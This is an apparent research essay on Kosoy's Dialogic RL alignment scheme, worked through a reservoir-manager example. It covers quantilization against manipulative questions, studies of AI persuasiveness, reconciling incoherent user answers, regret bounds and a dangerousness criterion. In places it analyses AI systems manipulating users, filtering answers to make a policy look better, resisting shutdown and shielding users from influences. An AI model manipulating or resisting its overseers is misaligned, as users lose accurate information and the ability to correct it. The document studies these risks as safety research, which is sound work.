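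Adding randomness isn't enough. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. Agents that add ordinary random exploration almost always end up in the corrupt state. Similarly, if a manipulative question could be worded in thousands of ways, an AI that chose among high-scoring wordings with equal probability would probably pick a manipulative one. A quantilizer is safe only if the manipulative wordings have a low total probability in the trusted distribution.

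*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, an online discussion, considers discarding the highest-scoring options as well. This helps if the dangerous questions score above, say, the 99.99th percentile and a question at the 99th is good enough, but it makes little difference if the dangerous questions are spread throughout the top 1 percent.

### Are useful questions easier to find than harmful ones?

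Kosoy's key assumption is that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one. For the bound, this means useful questions must be much more common than harmful ones in the trusted distribution. If one question in 100 is useful, the AI can set q to 0.01 and still find useful questions. To keep the risk over 1,000 questions below 1 percent, useful questions would have to be at least 100,000 times as common as harmful ones.

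Some everyday experience supports the assumption. Engineers, doctors and lawyers routinely ask people questions. Many of these questions are useful, and few seem to do lasting damage. Deliberately changing someone's values also seems harder than finding out whether they think a storm is likely, because it requires finding words that work on that particular person.

But useful questions become rarer as decisions get more complicated. Many simple questions would help an AI choose between two actions, while perhaps only one formula in a billion is relevant to a year of reservoir management. To find such a formula, the AI would have to make q so small that the bound would no longer limit harm.

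Harm also comes in degrees. Even the order of two questions can change people's answers, so almost every question has some effect. Suppose an average question from the trusted distribution raises the manager's storm estimate by 0.1 percentage points for no good reason. With q at 0.01, the bound allows an average increase of 10 points. That could raise the worried manager's estimate from 40 percent to 50, where they switch from holding to releasing.

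A series of questions can also manipulate a user even if each question is harmless by itself. Suppose three such questions each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, which would then produce the sequence once in a billion attempts. Quantilizing each question with q at 0.01 could raise each probability to 1 in 10, and the probability of the sequence to 1 in 1,000. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

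*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a form of independence between costs. The three questions would violate this assumption unless the model included their combined effect on the manager. The AI could instead quantilize over whole dialogues, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once, but the best 1 percent of ordinary dialogues might not be much better than a typical one.

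I find the assumption plausible for short, simple questions and doubtful for long ones with persuasive annotations.

### Where a trusted distribution would come from

MIRI's example of a trusted distribution is the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each one. For the reservoir, this could mean imitating the questions asked by experienced engineers and by facilitators of expert elicitation workshops. These people don't write in F, so somebody would first have to translate a large collection of their questions into it.

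A program could also generate formulas at random, which would rarely manipulate anyone but would seldom be useful. A language model would produce far more sensible questions, and it could write the annotations too. But these models learn partly from sales pitches and loaded questions, and are often trained further to win approval, so a developer couldn't assume that they would rarely write anything manipulative.

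It would be hard to check that a distribution of questions is safe enough. Even if inspectors found no harmful questions, they would need a random sample of about three million to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million is harmful. They would also need to recognise a manipulative question without being manipulated by it.

The distribution must cover annotations as well as formulas. If the AI samples a formula cautiously but then searches for the most effective annotation, the bound doesn't apply to the text the manager reads. Kosoy expects the AI to rely less on the initial distribution over time, as it learns which questions corrupt the user and avoids them.

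### How strongly AI systems persuade people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes. These are the average shifts compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic:

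| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

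Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and found that the effects had faded. Among those who answered about policies, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Fading offers little protection at the reservoir, where the AI might open the gates within minutes of hearing an answer.

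The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it provided more information. Its messages averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

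The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people with information, so these experiments are about arguments. The closest evidence on questions comes from the conversations led by humans. In 71 percent of those, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and attentive listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but this result groups questions with other methods and depends on the persuaders' own descriptions. Li and colleagues' earlier study offers more direct evidence about questions. Five minutes of questions from GPT-4 barely changed people's preferences, though GPT-4 was trying to learn those preferences, not change them.

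In Dialogic RL, the annotations seem more dangerous than the questions themselves, because an annotation can contain many claims. Limiting an annotation's length and number of factual claims would probably reduce the danger but not remove it, since the AI's messages of about 55 words still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. A system that chose its annotations this way might have larger effects than models that are only prompted to persuade.

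### When the user questions the AI

Dialogic RL has a second interface, through which the user can ask the AI questions in ordinary language. The AI translates each question into F and gives arguments for and against the accuracy of its translation, again using quantilization. The user can accept the translation or ask for another. Once the user accepts one, the AI answers as well as it can, though some questions may require a mathematical proof that it can't find.

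Letting the user ask questions can make the AI's own questions easier to answer. Suppose the AI asks the worried manager whether holding would be better than releasing after a warning. The manager thinks a storm has a 40 percent chance and that a warning doubles the odds, but can't work out the new chance, so they ask the AI, which replies that it is 57 percent. Holding would then be worth 0.43, less than the 0.5 the manager gives to releasing, so they can answer "no". The AI did the arithmetic using the manager's own beliefs and values. The manager could also ask what the AI plans to do with an answer before giving it.

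Kosoy warns that an accurate answer to a question about the future could manipulate the person who asked. Suppose the manager asks what the local newspaper will say about the dam in ten years if the AI adopts a certain policy, and in that future a campaign group uses a persuasive AI to write editorials. An accurate and detailed answer would reproduce one of them, and it could persuade the manager today just as it would persuade readers then, even if the AI that answers doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

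One proposed limit is to let the AI return only small amounts of data. If it must answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, for example, it can't return a written argument. But the limit has to apply to the whole dialogue. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a letter, so a determined user could extract a 50-word message of about 300 characters with 1,500 questions.

The other proposal is to design the AI's prior so that the AI can recognise such dangers itself. It could then refuse to answer, or leave out part of the answer and warn the user that the missing part might be harmful. This allows longer answers, but the user has no safe way to check what the AI has removed. An AI that removed persuasive complaints about a policy but kept persuasive praise would make the policy look better than it is.

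## Refusals, changed answers and contradictions

Even without being manipulated, the manager may refuse to answer a question, change an answer the next day, or give two answers that can't both be right. Kosoy proposes a remedy for each problem because she wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence.

### Refusals

Subjective regret normally compares the AI with an agent that knows everything the user believes and values. If the user won't answer some questions, the AI may be unable to match that agent. Kosoy suggests either assuming that the questions the user can answer are enough, or comparing the AI with an agent that knows only the answers the AI can obtain.

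In the earlier example of four possible managers, p is either 0.1 or 0.4 and r is either 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose the worried manager gives p but refuses to give r, the value of releasing. The AI now knows that holding is worth 0.6 but still expects releasing to be worth 0.65, so it releases. By the manager's values, releasing is worth only 0.5, so the AI's regret is 0.1 compared with an agent that knows r. An agent that knew only p would also have released, so by the weaker standard the regret is zero.

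Under the weaker standard, "obtainable" should cover any answer the manager would give to some harmless, well-explained question. If it covered only the answers the AI happened to get, an AI that asked nothing would always meet the standard. For example, a manager who won't name a value for r may still say that they prefer the gamble with a 65 percent chance of a full reservoir. The AI would learn from this that r is 0.5, so an AI that gave up after the first refusal would have a regret of 0.1 by this standard as well.

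A refusal can also be evidence of what a manager values. Suppose managers find it painful to think about the damage a release does, so those who value releasing at 0.5 refuse to answer 60 percent of the time and those who value it at 0.8 refuse 20 percent. After a refusal, the AI should be 75 percent sure that the manager values releasing at 0.5. The expected value of releasing falls to 0.575, so the AI holds, as a manager with that lower value would want.

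Refusing to answer also lets people distinguish ignorance from uncertainty, as Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. A manager who gives a probability of 0.5 may have good reasons to think the chances are even, or no idea at all. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* develops a method for combining forecasts that lets experts choose which events they assess.

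### Predicting an answer instead of asking

The AI can sometimes predict an answer instead of asking for it. Kosoy's scheme assumes that the user's knowledge state is regular enough for this. For example, the AI can calculate from the worried manager's earlier answers that the probability of the storm after a warning should be 0.57. But a real manager, asked directly, might say 0.8. The AI must distinguish between predicting what the manager's earlier answers imply and predicting what the manager would say.

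An AI that filled gaps in the manager's answers with colleagues' averages could create contradictions, even if each person's own answers were consistent. In an example by Predd and colleagues, three judges each estimate the probability of two of three things: event A, event B, and both events together. No judge's estimates contradict each other, but the averages are 0.1 for B and 0.2 for A and B together, which is impossible because both events can't be more likely than B alone.

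Kosoy points out that the AI can become certain of how the user would answer a question, but observation can't make it certain that no counterargument would change the answer. A prediction that the manager would approve a release may fail once somebody mentions the fish downstream.

Predicting the answers a manager would give in the distant future carries the same danger as describing that future to them, because a hostile AI might have influenced those answers. Kosoy proposes that the AI judge future answers by the manager's present beliefs. If the manager suspects that their future answers might be corrupted, the AI should give those answers less weight.

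### Contradictory probabilities

Suppose the worried manager gives a probability of 0.4 to a severe storm and 0.5 to a severe storm and a gate failure together. This is the conjunction fallacy, and estimates that break the rules of probability are called incoherent. Kosoy would have the AI explain the contradiction and ask the manager to resolve it.

Statisticians have a method that doesn't require another question, which is to move to the nearest coherent probabilities. If the corrected numbers are x for the storm and y for the storm with a gate failure, the AI minimises

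(x − 0.4)² + (y − 0.5)², with y no greater than x.

The solution is 0.45 for both. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general result that supports this kind of correction. For any incoherent set of probabilities and any continuous proper scoring rule, some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens. With the quadratic score, the nearest coherent set does this. These are the total penalties for the manager's two answers:

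| Outcome | Original answers (0.4 and 0.5) | Corrected answers (0.45 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| No severe storm | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| A storm, and the gates work | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| A storm, and the gates fail | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The correction also helps with real forecasts. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used data from 160 people who each gave probabilities for 34 events, such as the performance of stocks or the result of a basketball game. Removing each person's contradictions reduced the average quadratic penalty by 9 to 19 percent in five sets of data. The theorem guarantees some reduction. The corrected probabilities were also better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

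Better forecasts aren't necessarily closer to what the manager believes. The corrected answers imply that the gates are certain to fail if a severe storm comes, since 0.45 divided by 0.45 is 1. An AI that took this literally would see no point in keeping the gates ready for a storm. The manager may have misread the second question as "If a severe storm comes, how likely are the gates to fail?" In that case, the probability of both events is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the original 0.4 for the storm needed no correction. The AI could find this out by asking again.

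The small change from 0.4 to 0.45 lowers the value of holding from 0.6 to 0.55. If this manager valued releasing at 0.57, that would be enough to make the AI switch from holding to releasing, even though the manager had never changed their mind about the storm.

### How sure the person is of each answer

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) treats a person's answers like a surveyor's measurements. A surveyor's angles and distances rarely fit together exactly, and the laws of geometry help to correct them. In the paper's internal approach, the person has coherent probabilities that get distorted when stated, and the aim is to recover them. In the external approach, an investigator uses the answers as evidence about the world.

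Suppose the manager gives a storm a probability of 0.6 and no storm 0.3. The internal approach corrects the probability of a storm to 0.65. In an example by Lindley and colleagues, an investigator who started with even odds and considered the person a good judge would correct it to 0.77. That might be a better forecast, but 0.65 is the better estimate of what the manager believes, which is what Dialogic RL is meant to learn.

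Lindley and colleagues also ask how sure the person is of each answer, and adjust the less certain answers more. Suppose the manager says that the 0.4 for a storm could be off by 0.02, and the 0.5 for a storm together with a gate failure could be off by 0.1. The correction then moves both to about 0.404. The storm estimate barely changes, but because the two probabilities are equal, they still imply that the gates are certain to fail in a storm. If the manager misread a question, weighting the answers differently would not reveal the mistake.

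In another of their examples, a man estimated the probabilities of five causes of his own death, which together covered every possibility. His numbers added up to 0.83 instead of 1, perhaps because he found the subject unpleasant. Least squares adds 0.034 to each. If he had underestimated only cancer, because he couldn't bear to think about it, this adjustment would raise his estimate for cancer too little and make the other four less accurate.

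Lindley and colleagues accept that one could often just ask people to resolve their own inconsistencies, but they defend the formal model as a rational procedure that also shows what information a resolution needs. An AI with a user at hand can combine the two methods by using the corrected numbers provisionally and asking again if the contradiction could change its decision. It should also show the user what each solution would imply. Otherwise, a manager who wants to end the conversation might say "Fine, 0.4 for both," without realising that this means the gates are sure to fail in a storm.

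### Contradictions the AI should look for

Asking for the same number in two ways can improve an estimate. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks an energy crisis has a probability of 0.7, but also gives it 0.5 if new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and thinks the technology has an even chance of arriving. The last three answers imply 0.65, and combining this with the direct answer gives 0.67. If the errors in the answers are independent and the chance of new technology is exactly one half, the combined estimate is three times as precise (measured as the inverse of the variance) as the direct answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 50 percent more precise. The reservoir AI could also ask about floods with and without a gate failure, although the manager would have to answer more questions.

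Contradictions may also show which subjects a person doesn't know well. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* extends methods that weight forecasters by how incoherent their forecasts are. With only one manager, the AI could instead give less weight to answers on subjects where the manager often contradicts themselves.

But the AI won't find every contradiction. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note that checking whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their program instead checks small groups, such as A, B and "A and B". Suppose the manager gives the next flood a probability of 0.5 of coming in spring, 0.5 in summer and 0.5 in autumn, and correctly gives it a probability of 0 of coming in any two of them. Every such group passes the check, even though the probabilities for the three seasons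 add up to 1.5.

### Changed answers

If the manager changes an answer, the AI in Kosoy's first description of Dialogic RL trusts the later one. Suppose the worried manager values releasing at 0.5 on Monday and at 0.65 on Wednesday, while holding is still worth 0.6. The AI would then release. If it averaged the two answers, it would get 0.575 and hold.

Trusting the later answer makes sense if the manager learned something on Tuesday, perhaps by talking to farmers. If both answers are equally noisy reports of the same fixed value, averaging them is better. But the AI can't remove the noise by repeating the question. Lindley and colleagues point out that people usually remember their earlier answers, so repeated answers aren't independent.

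A person's later answer can be less accurate than an earlier one because of what they did in between. *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang, 2025) models a person who distorts their beliefs to feel better about past choices. For example, a manager who released water unnecessarily might later insist that a storm had been very likely. An AI that believed the manager would release water too readily next time.

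### Committed answers

Under Kosoy's commitment mechanism, the AI asks for a committed answer when it has to begin an irreversible course of action that depends on the answer, and not much earlier. This gives the user as much time to think as the situation allows.

Suppose the storm may arrive at 6 p.m. and lowering the reservoir takes six hours, so the AI must decide by noon. At 8 a.m., the worried manager thinks releasing water is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.8. They expect to know which by noon, after talking to the farmers.

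| When the AI asks | What it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Releases | 0.65 |
| Noon | Holds if r is 0.5, releases if r is 0.8 | 0.70 |
| After noon | Holds, because it is too late to release | 0.60 |

When the AI asks for the committed answer, it describes the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Here, holding keeps all the water but risks a flood, and releasing prevents the flood but loses water. Releasing for eight hours would lose more water and prevent no more flooding, so it isn't on the frontier. The manager can see that an answer below 0.6 will make the AI hold and one above 0.6 will make it release.

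The manager may still change their mind. If they commit to 0.8 at noon and say 0.5 at 1 p.m., the dam has already released an hour's worth of water. The AI can't get that water back, but it should choose the best action from then on, which might be to close the gates again. Kosoy compares this to subgame perfection, the game theory term for plans that remain the best choice at every later point, even after mistakes.

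With a noon deadline and a storm approaching, the manager may think less clearly than they did on Monday. Refusing to answer is also no longer neutral, because only holding is possible after noon. The AI also has to decide which actions are irreversible enough to ask about. Every release loses some water permanently, so an AI that asked before each one would interrupt the manager constantly.

### One person as many players

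Kosoy later proposed a more general model for users who change their minds in ways that Bayes' rule can't describe. She treats the user as a separate player in a game for each possible history of the AI's actions and observations. Each player chooses the AI's next action after that history, and judges the AI's whole policy by the beliefs and values the user has at that point. The AI follows an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Economists use similar games to study temptation, and Yang's model of cognitive dissonance is a game between two selves.

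Suppose that on Tuesday the AI can lock the gates shut for maintenance until after the storm. The worried manager gives the storm a probability of 0.4 and releasing a value of 0.5, so locking the gates is worth 0.6. Whether to leave them usable depends on how the manager expects to think on Thursday. If the manager will have a perfect forecast by then, they will release before a storm and hold otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. If they will panic and release whatever the forecast, leaving the gates usable is worth only 0.5.

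So the AI locks the gates if Tuesday's manager expects to panic. If the manager is unsure whether they will panic or have a perfect forecast, the AI leaves the gates usable as long as they put the chance of a perfect forecast above one in three. In Kosoy's terms, the AI has a reason to give the user's future self more power to the extent that the user expects their beliefs to become more accurate.

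Regret in this model is the sum of the AI's shortfalls over the moments that actually occur. The shortfall at each moment is how much worse the AI's action is than the best available one, judged by the user's beliefs and values at that moment and assuming equilibrium play afterwards. If the user updates on the AI's observations by Bayes' rule, this sum equals ordinary subjective regret.

Kosoy says that this approach makes a separate commitment mechanism unnecessary, because the AI can already decide whether to wait from the user's beliefs about their own future judgement. The approach also replaces the simple rule of trusting later answers, which is an improvement if Thursday's manager really would panic. But if Tuesday's manager is overconfident and wrongly expects to learn nothing useful, the AI may lock the gates against a better-informed manager. A game can also have several equilibria,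 and the AI would need some way to choose between them.

### Learning one's values and having them changed

Each player in Kosoy's game has their own reward function and may be uncertain about it, so she can distinguish two reasons why a manager who valued releasing at 0.5 last week might value it at 0.8 today. The manager may have learned more about what they wanted all along, which she calls a legitimate change, or their reward function may have changed, which she calls illegitimate. The equilibrium policy encourages legitimate changes and avoids illegitimate ones.

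The manager who talks to the farmers before noon is learning. Judged by the manager's values at 8 a.m., waiting for that conversation raises the expected reward from 0.65 to 0.70, so the AI has a reason to arrange it. Now suppose the manager values releasing at 0.5, and an advertising campaign would raise that to 0.8. After the campaign, the manager would release instead of holding. By the original values, releasing is worth 0.1 less than holding, so the AI has a reason to keep the campaign from reaching the manager.

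Kosoy made a related argument in a comment on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017). She thought freezing a person's current reward function was correct "by definition", because an agent that follows a utility function will usually want any new agent it designs to follow the same function.

But people's values also change in ways that few would call illegitimate. If the manager takes up fishing, they may come to care about fish for the first time. This could lead to decisions about the dam that are worse by their current values, so the AI would have a reason to keep them away from the river. One reply is that most people want to be free to develop, and this wish is part of their current reward function. The AI would then have to learn how strong the wish is and which influences it covers, and that may be harder than learning r.

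The AI also can't distinguish the two kinds of change using only the answers, since both managers go from 0.5 to 0.8. It could ask in advance, "If you talked to the farmers and then valued releasing at 0.8, would you trust that answer more than today's?" This helps if the manager has a view. If people partly construct their values when asked, there may be no earlier value for the manager to discover.

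### Beliefs that change within minutes

The game allows the user's beliefs to change over time, but an AI can learn them only if they stay fairly stable while it asks. Kosoy acknowledges that this stability is probably unrealistic. The answers to many pairs of ordinary, harmless questions may depend on which question comes first, so a user's beliefs may not be coherent even for a few minutes.

She replies that if incoherent beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. The model would have to be more general, but she doesn't expect the learning problem to become much harder.

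This is convincing if the interpretations lead to similar decisions. If the worried manager's answers fit a storm probability of either 0.38 or 0.42, holding is better in both cases. But the calm manager's answers might fit an r of either 0.7 or 0.85, as in the earlier example. After the warning, the AI should hold if r is 0.7 and release if it is 0.85, so just picking one value would make the decision about the gates arbitrary.

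The AI can do better by comparing the possible losses. Holding is worth 0.818, so releasing would lose 0.118 if r is 0.7, while holding would lose only 0.032 if r is 0.85. By the minimax regret rule, the AI should hold, even though it can't tell which value of r is the manager's.

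## What the answers can guarantee

Kosoy would like a theorem about how well the AI will act once it gets past the refusals and contradictions and learns what the reservoir manager believes and values. No proof of one seems to have been published for Dialogic RL as a whole, but researchers have proved results about simpler systems, and Kosoy has described what a guarantee for the whole scheme should cover.

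### Subjective regret

Kosoy's main criterion is a bound on subjective regret. Let Rₙ be the reward at step n, measured by the manager's values, and let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the manager's own lights, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[(1 − γ) Σ γⁿ Rₙ | π],

where the expected value uses the manager's probabilities. (The factor 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1 if every reward is.) The subjective regret of π is

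max V(π′) − V(π),

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. Kosoy wants this to shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1. The AI then has a long future to plan for, so its losses while it is still learning about the manager hardly matter, unless they are permanent.

Ordinary regret has the same form but uses the true probabilities, so the two can differ. Under the worried manager's beliefs, holding is worth 0.6 and releasing 0.5, so holding has no subjective regret. If the real chance of a storm is 0.7, holding is worth only 0.3, and the AI should have released.

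In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues for the standard that allows this mistake because someone deciding whether to run an AI can judge it only by their own beliefs. By those beliefs, the best AI is one that maximises expected utility according to the same beliefs and the person's own values. An AI with different starting beliefs might be better informed, but it might also become convinced of something the person would never accept. Kosoy worries most about hypotheses that contain a hostile agent, such as the hypothesis that the AI is in a simulation whose operators have their own goals.

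### Does this limit the AI to what the user knows?

An AI that acts on the manager's beliefs doesn't have to act on the manager's evidence. Suppose the worried manager believes that a certain forecasting service is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a storm is coming, but has no time to read its forecasts. The AI can read them. By the manager's beliefs, these are the values of three policies:

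| Policy | Value | Subjective regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always hold | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Release if the service forecasts a storm, otherwise hold | 0.75 | 0 |

An AI that did what the manager would have done unaided would have a subjective regret of 0.15. The standard allows the AI to know more than the manager and penalises it for ignoring evidence that the manager trusts.

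The same calculation applies if the forecast comes from a simulation that would take the manager a thousand years to do by hand. The manager only needs a belief about how reliable its output would be. Kosoy models this with what she now calls metacognitive agents, which have an internal interface for running programs as well as an external one for acting in the world. Such an agent can hold beliefs about what a program will output and what that output would imply about the weather, then run the program and update. Kosoy assumes that running most programs has no irreversible side effects, but she allows for exceptions because a program might exploit a hardware flaw or simulate a hostile agent that escapes.

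This answers most of the worry, except when the manager is completely certain of something false. If the manager gives the gates zero probability of jamming, no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, and an AI that shared this belief would explain away every sign of a jam. If the manager gave it even one chance in a million, enough evidence could correct the belief. The AI therefore shouldn't take "That's impossible" as a probability of exactly zero, and could ask what the manager would think if a sensor reported a jam.

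Even if the AI knew the manager's beliefs exactly, it might take too long to find the best policy. When some mistakes are irreversible, approximating the best policy is NP-hard, even with a small number of hypotheses that involve no randomness.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example of why learning by trial and error can fail. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, its first action may put it in the trap. Every policy has a regret of at least about 0.5 when averaged over the two possibilities, however long the agent learns.

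Most theorems about regret avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent periodically gets to start again. Without such an assumption, an agent that must eventually discover every opportunity is in danger, because it has to keep trying things, including any that are fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment, then, under an assumption about the true environment, it will certainly end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

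Subjective regret makes the problem easier because it doesn't require the AI to do the impossible. If the manager also has no idea which action is fatal, then by the manager's beliefs no policy is worth more than about 0.5, and an AI that guesses has no regret. But if the manager knows and the AI doesn't, the AI has to find out before it acts.

Until it does, Kosoy would have the AI follow its baseline policy. At the reservoir, a baseline of doing nothing would keep the gates shut and lead to a flood if a severe storm came, so imitating the manager is probably a safer baseline. Kosoy needs the baseline to be safe only for a while. She assumes that the world is stable in the short term and dangerous in the long term, so the AI has time to learn first but can't follow the baseline forever.

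One way to move beyond the baseline is what she calls the Expanding Safety Envelope. Suppose the AI knows that a release of 50 cubic metres per second is safe. By releasing that much and watching the river gauges, it may learn that 100 is safe too, and from there that 200 is. The guarantee would compare the AI with the best policy that uses only actions the AI could discover to be safe in this way. If the river behaves unpredictably between 200 and 400, the AI may never find out that 400 is safe, but this wouldn't violate the guarantee. In Dialogic RL the AI could also ask, and a manager who remembers a release of 400 could tell it what happened, so that it wouldn't need to experiment.

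### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is the closest method to Dialogic RL for which she has proved a regret bound. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the decision to an advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and the result, and the advisor doesn't have to explain the choice.

The proof requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", which means that they never take an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every state, they have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. A mediocre advisor can meet both conditions, such as someone who usually runs the reservoir wastefully but never floods the valley and always has a small chance of making the best choice.

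The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It then works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
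3. It updates its probabilities after each observation, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the example with two actions, a sane advisor always takes the safe one, so the AI can learn which action is safe by delegating once.

If γ is close enough to 1, the regret is less than

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, so the agent needs the advisor for a thousandth of the share of steps it did before.

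The number of hypotheses is a bigger problem. With everything else fixed, keeping the same limit with 1,000 hypotheses instead of 10 would require a horizon about 3 trillion times as long. The agent may do far better in practice than this limit implies, but 1,000 is tiny compared with the number of managers F could describe.

The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that one of the hypotheses is true. The agent knows how much reward each state is worth, whereas in Dialogic RL the AI has to learn this from the user. An earlier variant, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns the rewards from the advisor, and even allows for corrupt states in which the advisor's behaviour stops being informative. But it needs a better advisor, who takes the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement,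 but it assumes the agent can observe its rewards. So in these results, a person who is less competent at acting can't also be the AI's only source of information about values. Questions might provide the missing information, but someone would have to prove that they do.

Later work by other researchers removes the limit on the number of states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from any it has seen. The agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero, even if it never sees the same state twice. However, the paper measures regret against the mentor, not the best policy. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can end up doing much better than its advisor.

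Similarity also becomes less helpful as situations get more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the limit on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the limit on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps when one number describes the state, such as the water level, and about 4 million times as many when it takes ten.

### When no hypothesis fits the user

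A subjective regret bound for Dialogic RL would normally assume realizability, as the bounds for delegative reinforcement learning do. This means that one of the AI's hypotheses is true, so here one of them would have to describe the manager's beliefs and values correctly.

Suppose that under every hypothesis the AI considers, the manager has a single value for releasing water, whatever the season. The real manager, who gives the storm a probability of 0.4, values releasing at 0.8 in winter, when the fields are bare, and at 0.3 in summer, when they are planted. The AI asks several times in winter, always hears 0.8 and becomes certain that this is the value. In summer it releases water that the manager would have held, and loses 0.3 by the manager's values. It had no reason to ask again, because the answer did not depend on the season under any of its hypotheses.

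Kosoy regards this as the criterion's main weakness. If no hypothesis fits, the bound guarantees nothing. She is especially concerned about AI systems that are powerful enough to do catastrophic damage but model people too poorly to realise that they shouldn't. She thinks cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

A partial remedy is to let hypotheses leave some things open. For example, a hypothesis could set the value of releasing at 0.8 in winter and leave its value in summer unspecified. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning with sets of probability distributions, is based on this idea. The AI plans for the worst case among the possibilities a hypothesis leaves open. It would therefore hold in summer, since releasing might be worth almost nothing.

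### Dangerousness

Kosoy also responds by adding a second criterion, that the AI shouldn't make things much worse than they would have been without it. This should hold even if the AI can't model the user well, as long as the world satisfies a few basic assumptions, for example that the baseline is fairly safe, that most questions are fairly safe and that people's beliefs don't change too quickly.

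To define it, she considers an event S that the AI could observe. One policy follows the baseline until S happens and then switches to the best policy by the user's beliefs and values. The other follows the AI's learning algorithm until S and then makes the same switch. The "S-dangerousness" of the algorithm is

V(baseline until S) − V(learning algorithm until S).

If this is zero or negative, the user loses nothing by having run the AI up to that point.

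For example, suppose the worried manager expects a perfect forecast on Thursday, and let S be its arrival. The baseline leaves the gates shut but usable. On Tuesday, the learning algorithm seals them, which saves maintenance worth 0.02.

| | Baseline | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody switches policy | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Value with a switch to the best policy on Thursday | 0.80 | 0.62 |

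Without the switch, the algorithm looks slightly better than the baseline. But somebody who could have used Thursday's forecast would find the gates already sealed, so the S-dangerousness is 0.18. Kosoy includes S because an AI might do no harm today and still destroy options that the user, or a better AI, could have used later. She wants a bound that holds for every S.

The criterion also limits how an AI can resist shutdown. Suppose the manager tries to turn the AI off, the baseline is to comply, and the manager's stated beliefs support the decision. If the AI did something irreversible to the manager to stay on, it would permanently lose value by the manager's standards. Even harmless resistance would lose more value the longer it lasted. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly, and only in ways that do no lasting damage.

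Low dangerousness doesn't mean the AI is useful, or even that the outcome is good. If the baseline is to keep the gates shut, an AI that lets the valley flood has a dangerousness of zero. But the criterion could allow developers to use methods that nobody fully understands. Each proposed action would come with a formal certificate that it is safe, which a simple program would check. People would then have to trust only the checker, provided that the system proposing the actions had no other way to affect the world.

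### What 300 correct predictions show

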